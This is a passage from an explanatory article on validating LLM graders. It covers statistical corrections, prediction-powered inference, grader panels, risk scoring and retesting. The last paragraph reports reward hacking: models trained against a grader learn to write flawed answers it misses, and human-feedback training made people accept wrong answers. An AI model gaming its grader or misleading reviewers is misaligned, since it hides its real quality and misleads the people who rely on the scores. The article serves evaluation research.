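The correction with shared rates put the better model far behind, and its interval excluded the true value. Separate rates avoided this false certainty but gave intervals too wide to be useful. J gave advance warning of both problems, since with Mistral Large it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and weakening the claim if J is low or the difference is large. A small measured difference doesn't make the shared correction safe, however. In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction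 still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

The rates may also change as models improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three graders decide whether code changes by 35 AI agents fixed 250 software problems, and used the software's own tests as the reference. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest grader, accepted 40% of a typical agent's failed fixes, but the figure ranged from 2% to 69% across agents. All three graders accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more successful agents, even on the same problems (average rank correlation 0.82), which suggests that better agents' failed fixes look more like successful ones.

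This matters when a developer is deciding whether a new version is better than the last. One change of settings barely changed the test results (−0.4 points), but GPT-6 Sol scored the new version 9.6 points higher. Over 20 pairs of versions, the graders' uncorrected estimate of the difference was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of that increase is noise, because the correction divides by J, which was only about 0.2 to 0.4 for a typical agent, and dividing by such a small number magnifies errors.

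The same problem arises when researchers compare prompts instead of models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then tried several follow-up prompts. According to an automated grader, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. Using the reference labels for the same 300 pairs of replies, the difference was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Those labels came from another language model, so the study shows that graders can disagree about a comparison but doesn't establish which grader was right. Crayton's remedy of having the reference graders mark matched answers from both sides of the comparison also applies to expert grading.

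### Combining expert labels with automated ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of expert verdicts on the model's own answers to correct a large number of automated ones, without estimating the detection rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for pass/fail grading.

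1. Draw a random sample of the model's answers, say 100, and have both the experts and the grader mark them. Suppose the experts pass 56 and the grader passes 62.
2. Subtract one from the other. The grader is too generous by 6 points on average.
3. Have the grader alone mark another 1,000 answers. Suppose it passes 60%.
4. Subtract the 6 points, which gives an estimate of 54%.
5. Calculate an interval that allows for chance in both samples.

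With the rates from the example, the margin is about 8.5 points. The 100 expert verdicts alone would give 9.8. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the experts' pass rate and adjusts it only partly towards the automated result:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on the 1,000 − grader's pass rate on the 100)

The weight λ increases as the grader's verdicts follow the experts' more closely. Here the best value is about 0.6, so the estimate is 56 + 0.6 × (60 − 62), or about 55%, and the margin falls to 7.6 points. Getting the same margin from experts alone would take about 166 verdicts. If the grader were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the expert verdicts.

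The sample contains the model's own errors, so nobody has to assume that inserted errors resemble them. But each new model needs its own expert labels, and any mistakes by the experts carry over into the estimate. The sample also has to be random, because if experts mark only the hard answers, the grader's average error on those will not match its average error on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

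In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Neither grader was much better than chance on Gemma's answers.

The method can also save only a limited amount of expert work. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that a grader no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, and they found smaller savings in practice. Comparisons between similar models benefit even less, because two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only a few tasks reveal a difference, and the grader has to be right about those. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that adding the automated verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between two coding agents by only 5%.

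### Which single verdicts to trust

All these methods correct averages, so a doctor who knows that 54% of a model's answers are sound still can't tell whether the answer on the screen is one of them. The pass rate and detection rate can be used to make a first estimate for answers the grader passes. If 54% of all answers are sound, about 81% of the passed ones are. Researchers have tried to sort verdicts further, into those that are safe to accept and those that an expert should review.

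Agreement among several graders is a weaker signal when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when their mistakes are identical. In tests of panels made up of similar graders, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that predictions assuming independence were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation between errors cut that to less than 1 point. Using models from different companies may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even across companies.

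Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score, SCUR, that needs no expert labels and looks beyond the vote. It combines up to three warning signs:

- the panel as a whole has no clear preference between the two options
- individual graders are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the rest of the panel would predict
- the preference shifts when the options change places or the instructions become stricter

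On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the majority vote of 17 graders was wrong 23% of the time. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 6% of the time. A simpler measure based only on the panel's average confidence lowered the error rate to 8%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the full method. The gain was smaller on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, where the error rate fell from 37% to 24%.

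SCUR also did better than the simpler measures on verdicts that at least 80% of the graders shared. In one case the panel was unanimous and wrong, but its preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. The method can't detect an error that every grader makes confidently under all conditions. Because it only ranks verdicts by risk, even a very poor panel has a "lowest-risk half", and experts still have to check a sample from that half to find its error rate.

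The Trust or Escalate method uses a set of human-labelled answers to choose a confidence threshold above which the grader's verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, not to each one, and it depends on new answers resembling the labelled ones.

### Screening graders without experts

Checks without expert labels can rule out bad graders before experts spend time on the rest. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used such checks to screen five graders, each of which scored the same number of responses, 1,200, from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared the three graders that could run on local computers with the two commercial ones, and tested whether any grader favoured its own model family.

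Thirty-five responses ran on until they reached the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. One grader, Granite-4.2-30B, gave them almost the same marks for correctness and relevance as the complete responses. Even someone with no dental knowledge could see that something was wrong with those marks. Granite later failed the screening because its rankings differed too much from those of the commercial graders. The other two local graders passed.

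Passing shows only that a grader resembles the two commercial ones, which also differed from each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one version of the coach 0.88 for correctness and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.73, so at least one of those scores must be too high or too low. DeShong and colleagues plan to have experts grade the responses independently as a final stage, but have not yet done so.

More automated grading can't replace that stage. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a grader's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of an answer from the grader's preference for how it is presented. If a grader consistently prefers one model's longer answers, those answers may be better, or the grader may favor length. To tell which, researchers need expert labels, an experiment that varies length but not content, or an explicitly stated assumption.

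### When to test again

A supplier can update the model behind a grader, and the new version may have different detection and false-alarm rates even if the prompt stays the same. Retesting needs no new expert work, because the inserted errors and controls already exist. Testing both versions on the same copies also makes changes easier to see. Suppose that, out of 200 inserted errors, the updated grader misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. Its detection rate has fallen from 75% to 65%, and if each error was inserted into a different base answer, a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.002). Developers who adjust the prompt until it does well on these copies need new ones for the final test.

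A grader also needs to be tested again when the subject changes. Norman and colleagues found that some of their 21 graders moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

When the model being graded changes, rerunning the old copies can show whether the grader has changed too. As Li points out, it can't show whether the grader handles the new model's mistakes differently, so experts have to mark a sample of the new model's answers.

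The need is greatest when developers use the grader to train the model. The model earns a reward whenever the grader passes an answer, so it learns to write sound answers but also flawed ones that the grader misses. Suppose training leaves the share of sound answers at 54% but changes the errors so that the grader catches only 25% of them instead of 75%. The pass rate rises from 60% to 83%. Correcting it with the old rates gives an estimate of 89% sound answers, although the true share is still 54%. Li cites earlier research in which training against a fixed automated score eventually made models worse while the score kept rising. He also cites a study in which training on human feedback made people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.
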